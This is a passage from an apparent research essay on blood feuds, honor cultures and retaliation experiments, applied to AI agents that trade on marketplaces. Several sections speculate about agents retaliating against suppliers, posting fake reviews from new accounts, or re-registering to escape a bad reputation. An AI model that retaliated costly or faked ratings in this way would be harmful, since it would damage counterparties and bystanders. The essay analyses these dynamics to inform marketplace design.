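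A feud could start when one clan's livestock strayed into another's fields, when two clans claimed the same pasture, or when men from different tribes met by chance and traded insults. In Ergaver's account, a deliberate injury upset the balance of honor and power between two clans, and the injured clan restored it by returning the injury. Insults were especially dangerous because money could rarely make up for them. Montenegrins thought it dishonorable to avenge an accident, so a dying man would tell his family how he had received his wound.

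Avengers could hold any member of the killer's clan liable, so the whole clan stayed indoors for at least 24 hours after a killing. Staying indoors kept people safe and showed fear and humility, and a clan that failed to do it gave a fresh insult. By custom, avengers spared women, children and the old, and nobody poisoned a shared water source. Avengers sometimes broke these rules, and one settlement in 1643 included payment for the killing of a captain's wife. Novik (2026), in *On Revenge and Death*, finds a similar division of roles among Albanians in the Balkans, where men take revenge and suffer it, but a mother, wife or sister often urges a man to act for the sake of the family's good name.

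A man who failed to retaliate could be shunned by his own side. Axess' *A story of revenge and blood* quotes the anthropologist Anton Blok, who observed that dishonored people are shunned until they take revenge. *Honor and Violence* (Thrasher and Handfield, 2018) cites a study of the Pathans of Afghanistan, among whom everyone had a duty to ostracize a person who broke the code of honor. All members of a clan are safer if others fear it, but the man who goes out to kill bears most of the risk. The pressure from his own side discourages him from leaving the killing to someone else. *Blood Revenge in Civil War* makes the same argument about armed groups, whose members cannot easily leave the fighting to others if staying home brings disgrace.

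The formula in the previous section measures the harm of conceding only by what later challengers will do. Blok's observation adds a second harm, which comes from friends and relatives. A man may therefore take revenge that deters nobody, to keep his place among his own people. The two harms are hard to separate in the field, since relatives shame a man partly because they think his weakness endangers them.

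Feuding clans kept count of the killings and injuries on each side. In 1829, arbiters in the Brčeli tribe offset one killing against the killing that had avenged it, and put a price on a remaining wound and some damaged property. In the nineteenth century, the clans of several Montenegrin districts valued a death at about 133 Venetian gold coins and a severe wound at half that. The price could depend on the victim's clan as well as the loss. In neighboring Herzegovina, a death usually cost between 100 and 300 silver coins, but the price could rise to 600 if the victim's clan was large and strong. A killer's clan was apparently paying in part to avoid revenge, and a clan with a reputation for resolve could charge more.

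### Making peace without looking weak

In the chain-store model, a single concession exposes a player as weak, so a clan that asked for peace should have invited more attacks. Montenegrin clans got around this problem by using mediators. A feuding clan's chieftains could not propose a truce themselves, so they asked the chieftains of a third clan to carry the request. The mediators avoided the word "truce" and instead asked the victim's family to accept the other side as godparents, returning until the family let them in. Women sometimes came too, carrying babies in cradles. Ergaver explains that the babies stood for future alliances between the clans, but also displayed the size of the killer's clan and its ability to survive a longer feud.

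A truce took effect only when a guarantor accepted responsibility for it. He had to be a respected man who was on good terms with both households and had no feud of his own. He received no payment, and if the victim's family broke the truce, he had to kill the violator or lose his own honor. In one recorded formula, the guarantor warns that he "can forgive his own blood but not the blood of another". His reputation for resolve thus protected the truce, although the same kind of reputation had kept the feud going. The Albanian highlanders also raised the compensation for killing a man from the normal 3,000 grosh, a silver coin, to 11,000 if the killing broke a truce, and the community destroyed three houses belonging to the violator's closest relatives.

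During the truce, each side chose the same number of arbiters, often twelve. The arbiters questioned both parties, set the payments and decided how many new ties of godparenthood and sworn brotherhood the clans should form. A public ceremony completed the settlement. In a ceremony that the Russian ethnographer Pavel Rovinsky recorded in 1890, the killer's son, Jovo Bojković, crawled barefoot toward the victim's son, Jovo Zec, with a rifle hanging from his neck. Zec ran to lift him up, took the rifle, handed it back and pardoned him. Bojković also had to pay 163 gold coins and give a feast for Zec and 300 members of his clan.

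The Montenegrin settlement ceremony changed what it meant to accept money. The offender was publicly humiliated, while the head of the victim's family was called the "peace-giver" and sometimes returned the payment as a gift. Making peace this way was little evidence of weakness, because a strong man would have done the same. An AI agent that accepts a sum as a discount but refuses the same sum as a settlement makes a similar distinction. Changing the form of a settlement, but not the amount, may make concessions safer for such an agent.

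*The Nuer* (1940), by the British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard, describes how cattle herders in what is now South Sudan settled killings. The killer took refuge with a leopard-skin chief, a ritual figure who had no power to command anyone. The chief then negotiated a payment of cattle, ideally forty or more, to the dead man's relatives. Honor required the relatives to refuse at first. They gave in only after the chief had pressed them hard, so that they seemed to be yielding to him and not to the killer's family.

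Courts alone were not enough to prevent feuds in medieval Iceland. Until the 1260s, Icelanders had laws and a national assembly that heard cases, but no king or police. William Ian Miller explains in *Bloodtaking and Peacemaking* (1990) that the winner of a lawsuit had to enforce the judgment himself, so people moved between suing, arbitrating and killing within a single quarrel. In a passage that Thrasher and Handfield quote, Miller writes that Icelanders thought the total amount of honor was "constant at best". That belief makes compromise harder because two men competing for rank cannot both move up, whereas the two coffee companies could both have gained from a payment of $325.

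### Did divided loyalties keep the peace?

Max Gluckman, an anthropologist who drew heavily on the Nuer material, proposed a more general reason why feuds stay limited. In *The Peace in the Feud* (1955), he pointed out that a man owes loyalty to more than one group. He belongs to his father's kin, but he may live among other people and marry into another family. If his cousins feud with his wife's brothers, he loses whichever side wins. The more such ties there are, the more people on each side want compensation instead of revenge. Gluckman concluded that the threat of a feud can help keep the peace, because it gives people with ties to both sides a reason to intervene.

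Some evidence supports Gluckman's account of how conflicting loyalties restrain feuds. Evans-Pritchard found that Nuer from nearby villages usually settled a killing, while feuds between distant groups could drag on, and Nuer from different tribes did not compensate each other at all. But neighbors also have more to lose from a feud, whatever their family ties, because they meet every day. In *Retaliatory Violence in Human Prehistory* (2011), Boehm argued that lethal retaliation is widespread among foragers because brothers often live in the same band and nobody is strong enough to stop the fighting. This fits Gluckman's account fairly well, since brothers who live together have few conflicting loyalties. Montenegrin men also lived with their brothers. That may be why their treaties created so many godparents, since each of these ties gave somebody a personal reason to prevent the next fight.

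Two of the feuds in Ergaver fit this pattern less easily. The Paštrovići, a group of coastal clans under Venetian rule, bought a plot of land from the neighboring Maine in 1577 or 1578, and the Maine soon disputed the sale. Ottoman judges confirmed the purchase in 1579 and again in 1590, and the government in Constantinople also ruled for the buyers several times, but the quarrel became a blood feud that lasted until the 1640s. The other feud was between the Njeguši clan and the village of Špiljarji. The Njeguši complained to the Venetian governor about two plots in 1602, and years of raids and killings followed. The Sultan issued several decrees ordering the clan to stay off the land, but the clan ignored them until a peace treaty in 1620.

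Ergaver suggests that the Njeguši defied the decrees because the authorities treated the matter only as a land dispute, while the clan also expected compensation for its dead and wounded. The settlements dealt with those losses. In 1620, the Njeguši gave up their claims for casualties, in effect because their raids had already done enough damage. In 1643, arbiters made the Paštrovići pay 600 perper (a perper was worth half a gold ducat) for the captain's wife, and made the other side pay 900 for a dead man and 150 for a wounded one. The arbiters also cancelled one wound against another and required each side to form dozens of new ties with its victims' families.

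The arbiters of 1643 were friends of both parties, and such friendships presumably existed for much of the feud's six decades. These divided loyalties provided people who could settle the feud, but did not put enough pressure on the clans to accept a settlement. Custom was not enough by itself either, since Venetian officials brought the parties together in both cases. Outsiders seem to have helped most when they worked through the customary procedure. In 1693, a Venetian governor ordered the Paštrovići to make peace with the people of Grbalj by their usual methods. The Paštrovići were reluctant, but the order may have helped them by letting them propose a truce without seeming to have chosen it.

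More recent history also suggests that outside authority matters at least as much as family ties. Feuding in Albania faded under communist rule (1944–1991) and then revived. Mustafa and Young (2008), in *Feud narratives*, cite a report that classified 73 percent of murders and violent deaths in Albania in 1997 as revenge killings. The state had largely collapsed that year, so officials may have used the label loosely, but the figure is still high. An authority that people regard as an enemy can make feuding worse. According to *Blood Feuds in Serbia, Montenegro, and Albania Over the Past Two Centuries*, hostility toward a series of governments strengthened Kosovo Albanians' attachment to customary law.

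Feuds can also end without a state. In 1970, Albanian clans near Podgorica in Montenegro swore a collective oath to stop feuding. Exit News' *Albanians in Montenegro, 50 Years with No Blood Feud Killings* (2020) quotes residents who say everyone has kept the oath. A joint oath removes much of the danger of being the first to forgive, because a family that does not take revenge is keeping its word.

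### Herding, weak law and the American South

*Culture of Honor* (1996), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, argues that some societies develop these habits because a reputation for retaliation is most valuable where property is easy to steal and the law is too weak to protect it. Herders often live in such conditions. A thief can drive off a family's cattle in one night but cannot steal a farmer's field, and grazing land is usually remote and thinly populated. A herder who reacts violently to an insult shows potential thieves what would happen if they took his animals. The book adds that such attitudes can outlast the conditions that produced them.

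They used this theory to explain why white men in the rural South of the United States killed one another more often than those in the North. The difference appeared in killings that grew out of arguments, but not in killings during robberies or other crimes. Many settlers in the South were Scots-Irish, from the herding borderlands of Britain, whereas farming peoples settled much of the North.

Linquist, in *Which evolutionary model best explains the culture of honour?*, divides the thesis into two claims. One is that culture shapes how individuals react to an insult, which psychologists can test in a laboratory. The other is that herding and weak law produce the culture. Comparing the American North and South can't establish the second claim, because the regions differ in too many ways at once. Robert Edgerton's fieldwork in East Africa in the 1960s was better suited to testing it. He studied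 a herding community and a farming community in each of four peoples, and asked all eight the same questions. On many measures, the herders of different peoples resembled one another and differed from the farmers. They were more aggressive and readier to act on anger. Four pairs are a small sample, but the herders and farmers in each pair share a language and history.

*Socio-Ecological Roots of Cultures of Honor* (Uskul and Cross, 2020) reviews several larger comparisons. Across 18 small-scale societies, insults, fights and duels within the group were more common among herders, while farmers more often had explicit penalties for aggression. Across 51 countries between 2001 and 2005, scarce resources combined with weak law enforcement predicted homicide better than economic inequality, modernization, ethnic diversity or the ratio of men to women did. The second comparison is more relevant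 to AI agents because it tests general conditions that do not depend on livestock.

Researchers disagree most about the American South. Two studies in the review found that white men committed substantially more homicides in the South's historical herding areas than in its farming areas. Chu and colleagues found that the difference disappeared once they accounted for poverty among white residents. This is a serious objection, but adjusting for poverty may also remove part of the effect being tested. Dry or hilly land suitable only for herding may have kept people poor, which would make poverty partly a result of the conditions Nisbett and Cohen had in mind. Uskul and Cross note that more direct historical measures of herding would allow a better test.

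Other studies trace the settlers instead of the land. In one study in the review, the number of Presbyterian churches in 1850, a proxy for Scots-Irish settlement, predicted killings over arguments between 1983 and 1998 in areas where herding was important. The economist Pauline Grosjean (2014) compared Scots-Irish settlement in the 1790 census with homicide rates two centuries later. Places with more Scots-Irish settlers had more killings by white offenders, but only in the South, and the association was stronger where institutions had historically been weak. If inherited attitudes were enough, the settlers' descendants should have been more violent in other regions too. Weak law therefore seems to have sustained the culture, and it is probably a more important condition than herding.

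Yiming Cao and colleagues (2021) studied the question outside the United States. They combined ethnographic records of how peoples once made their living with data on folklore, recent armed conflict and a survey of attitudes in dozens of countries. Peoples who had relied more on herding told more stories about violence and revenge, and the regions where they live have more frequent and more severe conflict today. Their descendants also say they are more willing to take revenge. The conflict may also arise because herders often compete for water and pasture in places that governments barely control, but this does less to explain why people who no longer keep animals say they would avenge unfair treatment.

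### Presidents with something to prove

Concern for a reputation for resolve may also affect how governments fight. In *Resolve, Reputation, and War* (2012), Dafoe, working with Devin Caughey, compared the conflicts of US presidents from the South with those of other presidents. Both groups command the same armed forces and represent the same country, but the Southern presidents grew up in a culture that places more weight on resolve. Counting wars would be a poor test, because foreign governments might avoid provoking a president known to fight. Dafoe therefore used a mathematical model to derive several effects that should appear even if opponents do this.

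In the published version of the study, *Honor and War* (2016), Dafoe and Caughey report that military disputes under Southern presidents were about twice as likely to involve the use of force, lasted about twice as long, and were about three times as likely to end in an American victory. To check whether this could be chance, they compared the results with what they would get if they labeled presidents "Southern" at random. They also repeated the comparison on sets of presidents who were similar in other respects. The difference held up well. But there have been few Southern presidents, and they did not govern in randomly chosen periods. The study is good evidence that their disputes went differently, and somewhat weaker evidence that honor was the reason.

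In a second test, which does not rely on culture, Dafoe compared leaders of many countries early in their time in office with the same leaders later on. New leaders should care more about seeming resolute because they have little reputation yet and more time to benefit from one. The results again matched the predictions, with fairly large effects. Dafoe also tested and rejected other explanations, including that inexperience makes new leaders more aggressive. Similarly, the chain store has less reason to fight as the end of the game approaches. An AI agent that has just entered a market where others will remember its conduct has the same reason as a new leader to show toughness early.

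### Honor as a substitute for government

Thrasher and Handfield argue that honor norms serve some of the functions of a government where no effective government exists. Their account covers honor killings, in which a family attacks one of its own members, but their explanation of revenge is more useful here. It builds on Kreps and Wilson's chain-store model, in which an ordinary player fights to pass for a tough one. On this view, being honorable means not yet having been proven weak, which explains why most families in an honor society remain in good standing even though few enjoy fighting.

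The theory also explains why feuding families take turns. After a killing, only the victim's family has to prove itself, so it attacks next. Once it has struck back, the other family's honor is in doubt. Thrasher and Handfield expect this kind of violence to last a long time without necessarily becoming more severe. Researchers who look only for growing severity among AI agents could therefore miss a long series of equal reprisals, which might do more harm in total than an escalating conflict.

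Feuds can still grow. According to *Blood Revenge in Civil War*, avengers who cannot reach the person responsible may widen the range of people they are willing to attack, which brings in families that had no part in the original quarrel. The two sides may also disagree about the count of killings, and if each believes the other is one ahead, both have a reason to strike next. To stop this, the arbiters in Montenegro only had to establish a count that both clans would accept, without changing anyone's values.

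Otto, in *The cultural foundations of cooperation enforcement* (2026), asks why some societies rely on revenge while others rely on gossip. The paper models a deal worth 1. One player trusts another and offers a share r of the gain. The partner can accept the share honestly, or cheat and take everything, in which case the first player loses 1. The victim can then pay to inflict harm P on the cheat, and a fraction g of the population hears what happened. If people think that they owe honesty to everyone, including strangers, the smallest share that keeps a partner honest is:

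r = (1 − P)(1 − d) / (1 − d(1 − g))

As before, d is the discount factor. Revenge makes sense only in an honor culture, where others assume that a victim who does not retaliate is untrustworthy and safe to cheat. The most that a victim should then pay for revenge is:

highest cost worth paying = d[(1 − r)(1 − P) − r] / [(1 − d)(1 − P)]

As an illustration with numbers that are not from the paper, suppose that d is 0.9 and P is 0.3. If 10 percent of people hear about each deal, r is about 0.37, and the victim should give up no more than 0.95 for revenge. If half hear, r falls to about 0.13 and the limit rises to about 6.2. Gossip makes partners more honest, so the victim can offer them less and earn more from future deals, which makes a reputation that protects those deals worth more. Information that supports a reputation for cooperation can therefore make people willing to give up more to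 keep a reputation for resolve. The limit is zero in a culture that attaches no shame to being cheated, however fast news travels.

Otto tested the model on 128 preindustrial societies, using 2,552 passages from ethnographic texts to identify those that relied on revenge. A society qualified if revenge involved risk or loss for the avenger, was socially acceptable and was a response to many kinds of offense. The table shows the change in the probability that a society relied on revenge. The ranges cover five versions of the analysis with different control variables.

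| Characteristic of the society | Change in probability of relying on revenge |
|---|---|
| Stronger honor beliefs (one standard deviation) | +18 to +20 percentage points |
| More long-term thinking (one standard deviation) | +20 to +23 percentage points |
| More emphasis on returning favors (one standard deviation) | −20 to −24 percentage points |
| Punishes offenders by damaging their reputation | +14 to +20 percentage points |

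The result for honor beliefs is the least surprising. Like Fouka and Schläpfer, Otto measured culture through folklore, counting terms for revenge and anger against terms for forgiveness, and a society that practices revenge will naturally tell stories about it. The result for long-term thinking is more informative, because patient people might be expected to be more forgiving. It agrees with the cost formula, in which a higher d makes retaliation more worthwhile. The link with reputational punishment is weaker, and is clearly distinguishable from chance only in the version with the most controls. Still, it gives no sign that gossip replaces revenge, since the two tended to occur together.

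### How far the comparison with software agents goes

Field studies suggest that retaliation becomes a habit where property is easy to take, where no outside authority can settle disputes in a way both sides accept, and where reputations last long enough to be worth defending. It also requires observers who treat restraint as weakness. AI agents on an open marketplace could meet the first two conditions. A buyer that pays in advance can lose its money in seconds, and the seller may be in a country whose courts the buyer will never use. But human communities taught their members what counted as an insult and shamed those who ignored one, and agents may have nothing comparable.

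Kinship is one weak point in the comparison between feuds and conflicts among AI agents. In a feud, a person's relatives may suffer if he or she seems timid, and may refuse to eat with a relative who forgives. A software agent has no family to put this pressure on it. Other agents might still hold it responsible for what related agents do. If a supplier treats all the agents of one company, or all copies of one model, as a single party, an agent could face retaliation for a dispute it knew nothing about.

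Human feuds also differ in that people die in them. Money alone could not make up for a death, so Montenegrin settlements required feasts, oaths and godparents as well. Most injuries between commercial agents can be compensated with money, so they should be easier to settle. But fear of death restrained people. According to a Montenegrin proverb, one dead man frightens a hundred living ones. An agent that risks only a cancelled order has less reason to hold back from a small reprisal.

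Emotion makes human threats believable. Linquist describes the economist Robert Frank's argument that a man who plainly cannot control his anger deters thieves, because they know he will retaliate even when it is foolish. An agent that weighs whether each dispute is worth pursuing lacks this advantage, and a counterpart could exploit this. Its owner could make its threats believable by instructing it never to accept less than full compensation. If other agents knew about the instruction, it would deter them much as a bad temper does, and the agent could not relent unless the owner changed it.

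The largest difference may be that a Montenegrin could not leave his clan's feuds behind by changing his name, while an agent can often register again under a new one. The ability to re-register makes a reputation for resolve less valuable to build and easier to escape. It also removes a basis for peace, because a guarantor in Montenegro was useful only as long as everyone knew who he was and what he stood to lose. Agents that trade under an established company's name are closer to the clans in both respects.

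## Experiments with people on insult, audience and revenge

Experimenters can inflict the same small injury on two groups of people and vary who is watching, how much a person loses by responding, or whether the other side can hit back. If one group then retaliates more, they can attribute the difference to the condition they varied. Anthropologists could record that a Montenegrin avenged his brother, but they could not test whether he would have done so without his neighbors there. Experimenters can also look separately for each sign of honor-like escalation: a response that does the responder more harm than the injury did, a harsher response in front of others, and treating a concession as a loss of standing.

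### An insult in a hallway

The best-known experiments of this kind tested the culture-of-honor thesis on white male students at the University of Michigan. *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues, 1996) reports three experiments, with 83, 173 and 148 students. Each student walked down a narrow hallway to hand in a form. As students in the insult group walked back, a man working for the researchers slammed a filing cabinet drawer shut, bumped them with his shoulder and called them an "asshole". Students in the control group walked the same hallway undisturbed. The researchers counted anyone who had lived in the South for at least six years as a Southerner.

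In the first experiment, the students finished a story in which a man keeps making passes at another man's fiancée. In the second, the researchers measured two hormones in the students' saliva: cortisol, which rises with stress, and testosterone, which is associated with aggression and dominance. In the third, another accomplice, who was 6 feet 3 inches tall and weighed 250 pounds, walked straight at the student down a hallway with room for only one of them. The researchers recorded how close the student came before stepping aside. The student then shook hands with a smaller man, who rated on a seven-point scale how domineering the student seemed.

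| Measure | Southerners, insulted | Southerners, not insulted | Northerners, insulted | Northerners, not insulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ended the story with violence or a threat of it | 75% | 20% | 41% | 55% |
| Rise in cortisol | 79% | 42% | 33% | 39% |
| Rise in testosterone | 12% | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| Distance at which the student stepped aside | 37 inches | 108 inches | 59 inches | 75 inches |
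| Rating for dominance | 3.90 | 2.95 | 3.61 | 3.35 |

The insult reduced the distance at which Southerners stepped aside by about one standard deviation, a large effect. For Northerners, the reduction was about a quarter of a standard deviation. The hormone results were much weaker, with the insult raising Southerners' cortisol by about a quarter of a standard deviation and their testosterone by about a third of one.

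The third experiment also tested whether the students thought they had lost standing. Some of them met a witness to the insult and guessed what he thought of them. The most accurate guess would win $100. Southerners expected this witness to see them as less manly, courageous and tough, with an average guess of 3.05 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.48 among Southerners whom nobody had seen insulted. Their opinions of themselves did not fall. The insult therefore affected what they believed about their reputation, which is one part of the sign about standing. The experiment did not test the other part, refusing a settlement because of that belief, since nobody offered the students a settlement.

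Cohen and colleagues insulted some students in front of witnesses and others in private, expecting the public insult to have stronger effects. It did so only on the students' guesses about the witness's opinion of them. The researchers attribute this to a weak test, since the witnesses were strangers whom the students would never see again. That is reasonable, because a man has little to gain from impressing such people, but it doesn't explain why the private insult had an effect. The Southerners may have learned to respond to insults in places where reputation mattered, and kept the habit where it did not. An AI agent that learned to retaliate in a public market might likewise retaliate in a private channel. Comparing its behavior in the two settings would then not reveal that reputation was the original cause.

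Southerners did respond to an audience in one other test. The students chose how strong a series of electric shocks they would accept, first in front of two other people and then in private. (Nobody received a shock.) On average, Southerners chose 13 volts more in public than in private, and Northerners chose 4 volts more. The insult did not change this gap.

These experiments did not measure revenge, because the students had no opportunity to retaliate against the man who had insulted them, and the large man in the hallway had done nothing to them. The experiments therefore cannot show whether Southerners would accept a greater loss to answer an insult than the insult had caused them.

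Replication Index's *Social Psychology Textbook audiT* (2019) argues that only the hallway result is statistically clear. Word puzzles, ambiguous stories, questionnaires about macho behavior and other measures showed no difference between the regions, and a study with many measures will produce some positive results by chance. Cohen and colleagues explained that these measures had little to do with honor. Replication Index objects that they never tested whether the insult affected the honor-related measures more than the others. This is not entirely right, because their footnotes report such tests for the story about the fiancée and the guesses about reputation, and both supported the explanation. But they chose this explanation after seeing the results, so checking it properly would take a new experiment. Replication Index knew of no attempt to repeat the experiments.

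The study closest to a replication took place on a train between Amsterdam and Rotterdam. In *A Bumpy Train Ride*, IJzerman, van Dijk and Gallucci (2007) had an accomplice bump into every second man who boarded and tell him to watch it. All 42 passengers in the study then rated their agreement with statements such as "My honor is my reputation". Observers rated the insulted men's anger on a seven-point scale. The estimated rating was about 6.0 for men one standard deviation above the average in commitment to honor, and 3.5 for men one standard deviation below it. The accomplice insulted only 21 men, and the researchers measured anger but not retaliation. Still, the study tests the thesis more directly because it compares people by their beliefs instead of their birthplace.

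### Paying to save face

Johnson's *Compliance, deterrent threats, and the need to save face* describes an experiment from Bert Brown's *The Effects of Need to Maintain Face on Interpersonal Bargaining* (1968), in which a programmed opponent systematically exploited players in a bargaining game. An audience then told some players that they had looked foolish and weak, and others that they had looked good. The humiliated players were more likely to retaliate and did so more severely, although they had to give up earnings to do it.

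Brown's experiment is closer to the coffee dispute than the hallway experiments are. Every player had suffered the same kind of exploitation, so the financial loss cannot explain why some retaliated more. The players who held back were those whose audience had approved of them. The result shows both the sign about standing and a willingness to lose money, although Johnson's summary doesn't say whether players gave up more than they had lost to the exploitation. The result also suggests that observers can calm a dispute. If other buyers had written in the public thread that a $250 credit was a fair offer, the café agent would have had less reason to refuse it.

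Johnson's own experiment, from 1971, examined how people respond to a threat. Twenty male students each raced an opponent across a map toward goals worth different numbers of points, and the points determined their pay. The best goal was worth 3,000 points and another was worth 1,000. The opponent, who was working with the experimenter, sent a note threatening to fine the student 3,000 points if he went for the best goal. A student who defied the threat and won the race could end up with nothing.

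A second person called out the moves and plotted them on a wall map. For ten of the students this was a man, and nine of them obeyed the threat at once. For the other ten it was an attractive woman, and only two obeyed at once. Four more resisted at first and then gave in, and four never gave in. The difference is large, but the groups were small. Both groups had an observer, so the experiment tested whose opinion mattered to the students rather than whether being watched mattered. That may be why Johnson found a large effect when Cohen and colleagues found almost none. For an AI agent, the important observers are probably those that will decide whether to trade with it or challenge it later.

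In a questionnaire afterward, the students with the female observer were less likely to think that greed had motivated the opponent. Johnson infers that they saw the threat as an attack on themselves rather than a move in a game about money. He recommends making threats in private. A public threat may be more credible, but it is also harder for the other side to give in to. The same would apply to a demand for payment in a thread that thirty suppliers can read.

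Johnson also mentions an experiment he ran with Dean Pruitt in 1970, in which bargainers with a strong need to save face were less likely to reach agreement unless an outsider intervened. This result agrees with the evidence from Montenegro, where a clan could accept a truce from mediators that it could not have proposed itself.

People may also retaliate at a loss to themselves because they want to protect their property. Geniole, Cunningham and colleagues (2015) asked people who had retaliated at a loss what they thought it achieved. The 35 men retaliated more if they saw it as a way to protect their status, and the 53 women if they saw it as a way to protect their resources. These correlations rely on people's own explanations, which may be rationalizations, but they show why the size of a reprisal is weak evidence of its motive. An agent could retaliate against a supplier just to prevent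 another late delivery, and do so as harshly as if it were protecting its reputation, whether or not anyone else was watching.

### When punishment can be answered

Economists study punishment with the public goods game. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025) describes a 2014 version by Matthew Feinberg and colleagues. Each of four players receives 10 points and decides how many to put into a shared fund, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among all four. If everyone contributes all 10 points, each player ends up with 20. If one player contributes nothing and the others contribute everything, the free rider ends up with 25 and the others with 15.

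Earlier experiments had found that people contribute more to a public good when they can pay to reduce a free rider's earnings, but punished players in those games could not retaliate. In *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Good Games* (2008), Nikos Nikiforakis added a stage in which players could pay to punish whoever had just punished them. Players retaliated for about a quarter of all punishments. Cooperative players then became less willing to punish free riders, and cooperation broke down. These groups earned less than groups that could not punish.

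Nikiforakis concluded that players retaliated partly to return the harm and partly for strategic reasons. The strategic part looks like concern for a reputation for resolve, since a player known to answer every punishment should be punished less often. But this reputation can protect the player whose bad behavior prompted the punishment. If the coffee distributor's other customers conclude from the cancelled order that complaining is dangerous, the distributor has gained that reputation and can deliver late more often.

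In *Punishment, Counterpunishment and Sanction Enforcement in a Social Dilemma Experiment* (2007), Laurent Denant-Boemont, David Masclet and Charles Noussair varied whether players could avenge punishments they had received and whether they could punish others for how they had treated third parties. Revenge lowered contributions. Players also punished those who had failed to punish a free rider. This raised contributions, but by less than revenge lowered them. When players had five unrestricted rounds of punishment, they contributed and earned less than when they had only one.

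Publicizing who punished whom can therefore help a group put pressure on members who leave enforcement to others, as Montenegrin clans did, but it also lets the target learn whom to attack. In this experiment, the harm from revenge was greater. A marketplace that publishes every rating with its author's name makes both possible.

Katrin Fehl and colleagues looked for longer exchanges of punishment in *I Dare You to Punish Me* (2012). When two people played a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by exploiting the other but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does, they rarely punished each other and vendettas were scarce. In a public goods game with a larger group, players often retaliated, and some kept exchanging punishments at considerable cost. This was most likely when the first punishment was unjustified or its reason was unclear. A few players saved their punishment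 for the last possible moment, when nobody could retaliate, which suggests they expected a vendetta.

The larger group provided an audience, but it also made it harder to tell whom a punishment was meant to correct, so comparing the two games does not isolate the effect of being observed. The finding that unclear punishments matter is more useful. If the café agent had explained that it was withholding payment because it had lost a certain amount in sales, the distributor's agent would have been less likely to see an unprovoked attack. Fehl and colleagues also found that cooperation rose in the public goods game despite the retaliation, whereas it collapsed in Nikiforakis' experiment, so allowing people to answer punishment is evidently risky but does not always destroy cooperation.

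Feinberg and colleagues gave players other ways to deal with free riders. In one condition, players could send an anonymous note about a group member to that person's next partners. In another, they could also vote anonymously to exclude someone from a round. Notes increased contributions, and adding the vote increased them further. Excluded players had no way to retaliate and, because the notes and votes were anonymous, would not have known whom to blame. These methods build reputations for cooperation without giving anyone a chance to show resolve. But the notes worked in a supervised laboratory, and anonymous reports on an open registry are easy to fake.

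### Does a record of aggression deter attacks?

In public goods games, players who retaliate usually know who punished them. The sociologist Stephen Benard studied what happens when strangers can see how aggressive someone has been. In experiments he published in 2013 and 2015, people yielded more often to a partner who had been aggressive toward them, and also to one with a reputation for aggression. A visible record therefore deterred attacks, as the chain-store model predicts.

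In the 2015 experiment, people became more aggressive when they could earn a reputation for hitting back, but not when they could earn one for attacking first. A record of hitting back also deterred others more effectively than a record of attacking first, and people saw it as more convincing evidence of underlying strength. This is probably the clearest laboratory evidence that a reputation for resolve can give people a reason to retaliate. A marketplace that records retaliation separately from unprovoked attacks, to avoid blaming victims, could therefore make retaliation more valuable.

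Outside the laboratory, however, many studies find that aggressive people suffer more violence than others. Benard, Berg and Mize (2017), in *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior?*, suggest that the results may differ because most experiments fix how strong each player is, whereas outside the laboratory a target can become more dangerous, for example by fetching a weapon. They cite a quarrel in Corsica in the 1850s in which a man threatened a larger opponent with a rock and then with a knife. The larger man disarmed him both times. The smaller man then borrowed a rifle, came back and shot him.

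To test this idea, Benard and colleagues had players choose whether to challenge or defer in a contest for 50 points. A player who challenged someone who deferred took all 50. If both deferred, each received 15. If both challenged, they fought, and the winner received 50 while the loser lost 100. In each round, a player could also pay to raise a "power rating", which improved the chance of winning a fight. Players could see whether their partner had challenged them the last time they met and had paid for power in each of the previous five rounds.

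Given the payoffs, a partner's record of challenging should do little to deter a player once power is cheap enough. A player with an even chance of winning should challenge if the partner is less than about 58 percent likely to challenge. A partner with a record of challenging will often seem more likely than that to challenge, so the player should defer. But if buying power raises the player's chance of winning above two thirds, challenging is better whatever the partner does, before subtracting the price of the power.

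In the first of the two experiments, 120 undergraduates played 35 rounds against computer-simulated partners. Benard and colleagues predicted that aggression would deter others when power was expensive, and would fail to deter them or even provoke retaliation when it was cheap. The results supported their predictions about deterrence at the high and low prices but not at a medium one. The price evidently matters, but it is unclear at what price deterrence stops working.

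AI agents may often be able to cheaply increase the harm they can do. An agent that loses an exchange of bad reviews can create more accounts and post more reviews, which costs a few cents on the registry described earlier. An agent that can retaliate only by withholding payment or giving up a supplier loses more. A record of retaliation should therefore be a better deterrent where agents can fight only by giving up real business, and is more likely to provoke the other side where they can use fake ratings.

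### Punishing to earn trust

*Third-Party Punishment as a Costly Signal of Trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) tested whether punishing can make a person seem trustworthy as well as dangerous. An observer watched one player refuse to share money with another, and could then pay to reduce the selfish player's earnings. The refusal had not harmed the observer, who gained nothing directly by punishing. A new player then learned what the observer had done and decided how much money to entrust to the observer. The experimenter tripled this amount, and the observer chose how much to return.

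Players entrusted more money to observers who had punished, and this trust was justified because punishers returned a larger share than non-punishers did. An observer who punishes can therefore recover the money spent on it from people who later offer better deals. The human result also shows that punishing a cheat can make a person look both willing to fight and unwilling to cheat. Cross and colleagues have since repeated the design with language models.

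Bystanders might therefore join other agents' quarrels in order to seem trustworthy. A third buyer that sees the café agent's complaint and stops ordering from the distributor may win other buyers' confidence, even if it has no idea who was right. In the experiment, everyone knew that the punished player had been selfish, whereas in a feud each side regards its own attack as justified. Observers may also see a victim's retaliation as less principled than punishment by someone with nothing at stake, so the café agent might earn less trust for its bad rating than the third buyer would for its boycott.

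When Jordan and colleagues also let observers help someone directly, the observers punished less, and others treated punishment as weaker evidence of character. Helping was a strong signal even when punishment was available. This is encouraging for marketplace designers, because agents with better ways to prove they are trustworthy may have less need to punish. Those alternatives would not satisfy an agent that wants others to think it is dangerous.

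### Escalation with nobody to impress

Some escalation has nothing to do with reputation, trust or even hostility. In *Two Eyes for an Eye* (2003), Sukhwinder Shergill and colleagues asked six pairs of people to take turns pressing on each other's fingers through a device that measured the force. They told each person to press exactly as hard as the other just had. The force rose by an average of 38 percent on each turn. At that rate, it would grow about thirteenfold in eight turns.

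The cause was a difference in perception. The brain predicts and dampens the sensations produced by a person's own movements, so people feel their own push as weaker than an equal push from someone else. People matched a force much more accurately when they used a joystick to control a motor instead of pushing directly. Each person in a pair could honestly believe they were only returning the force they had received.

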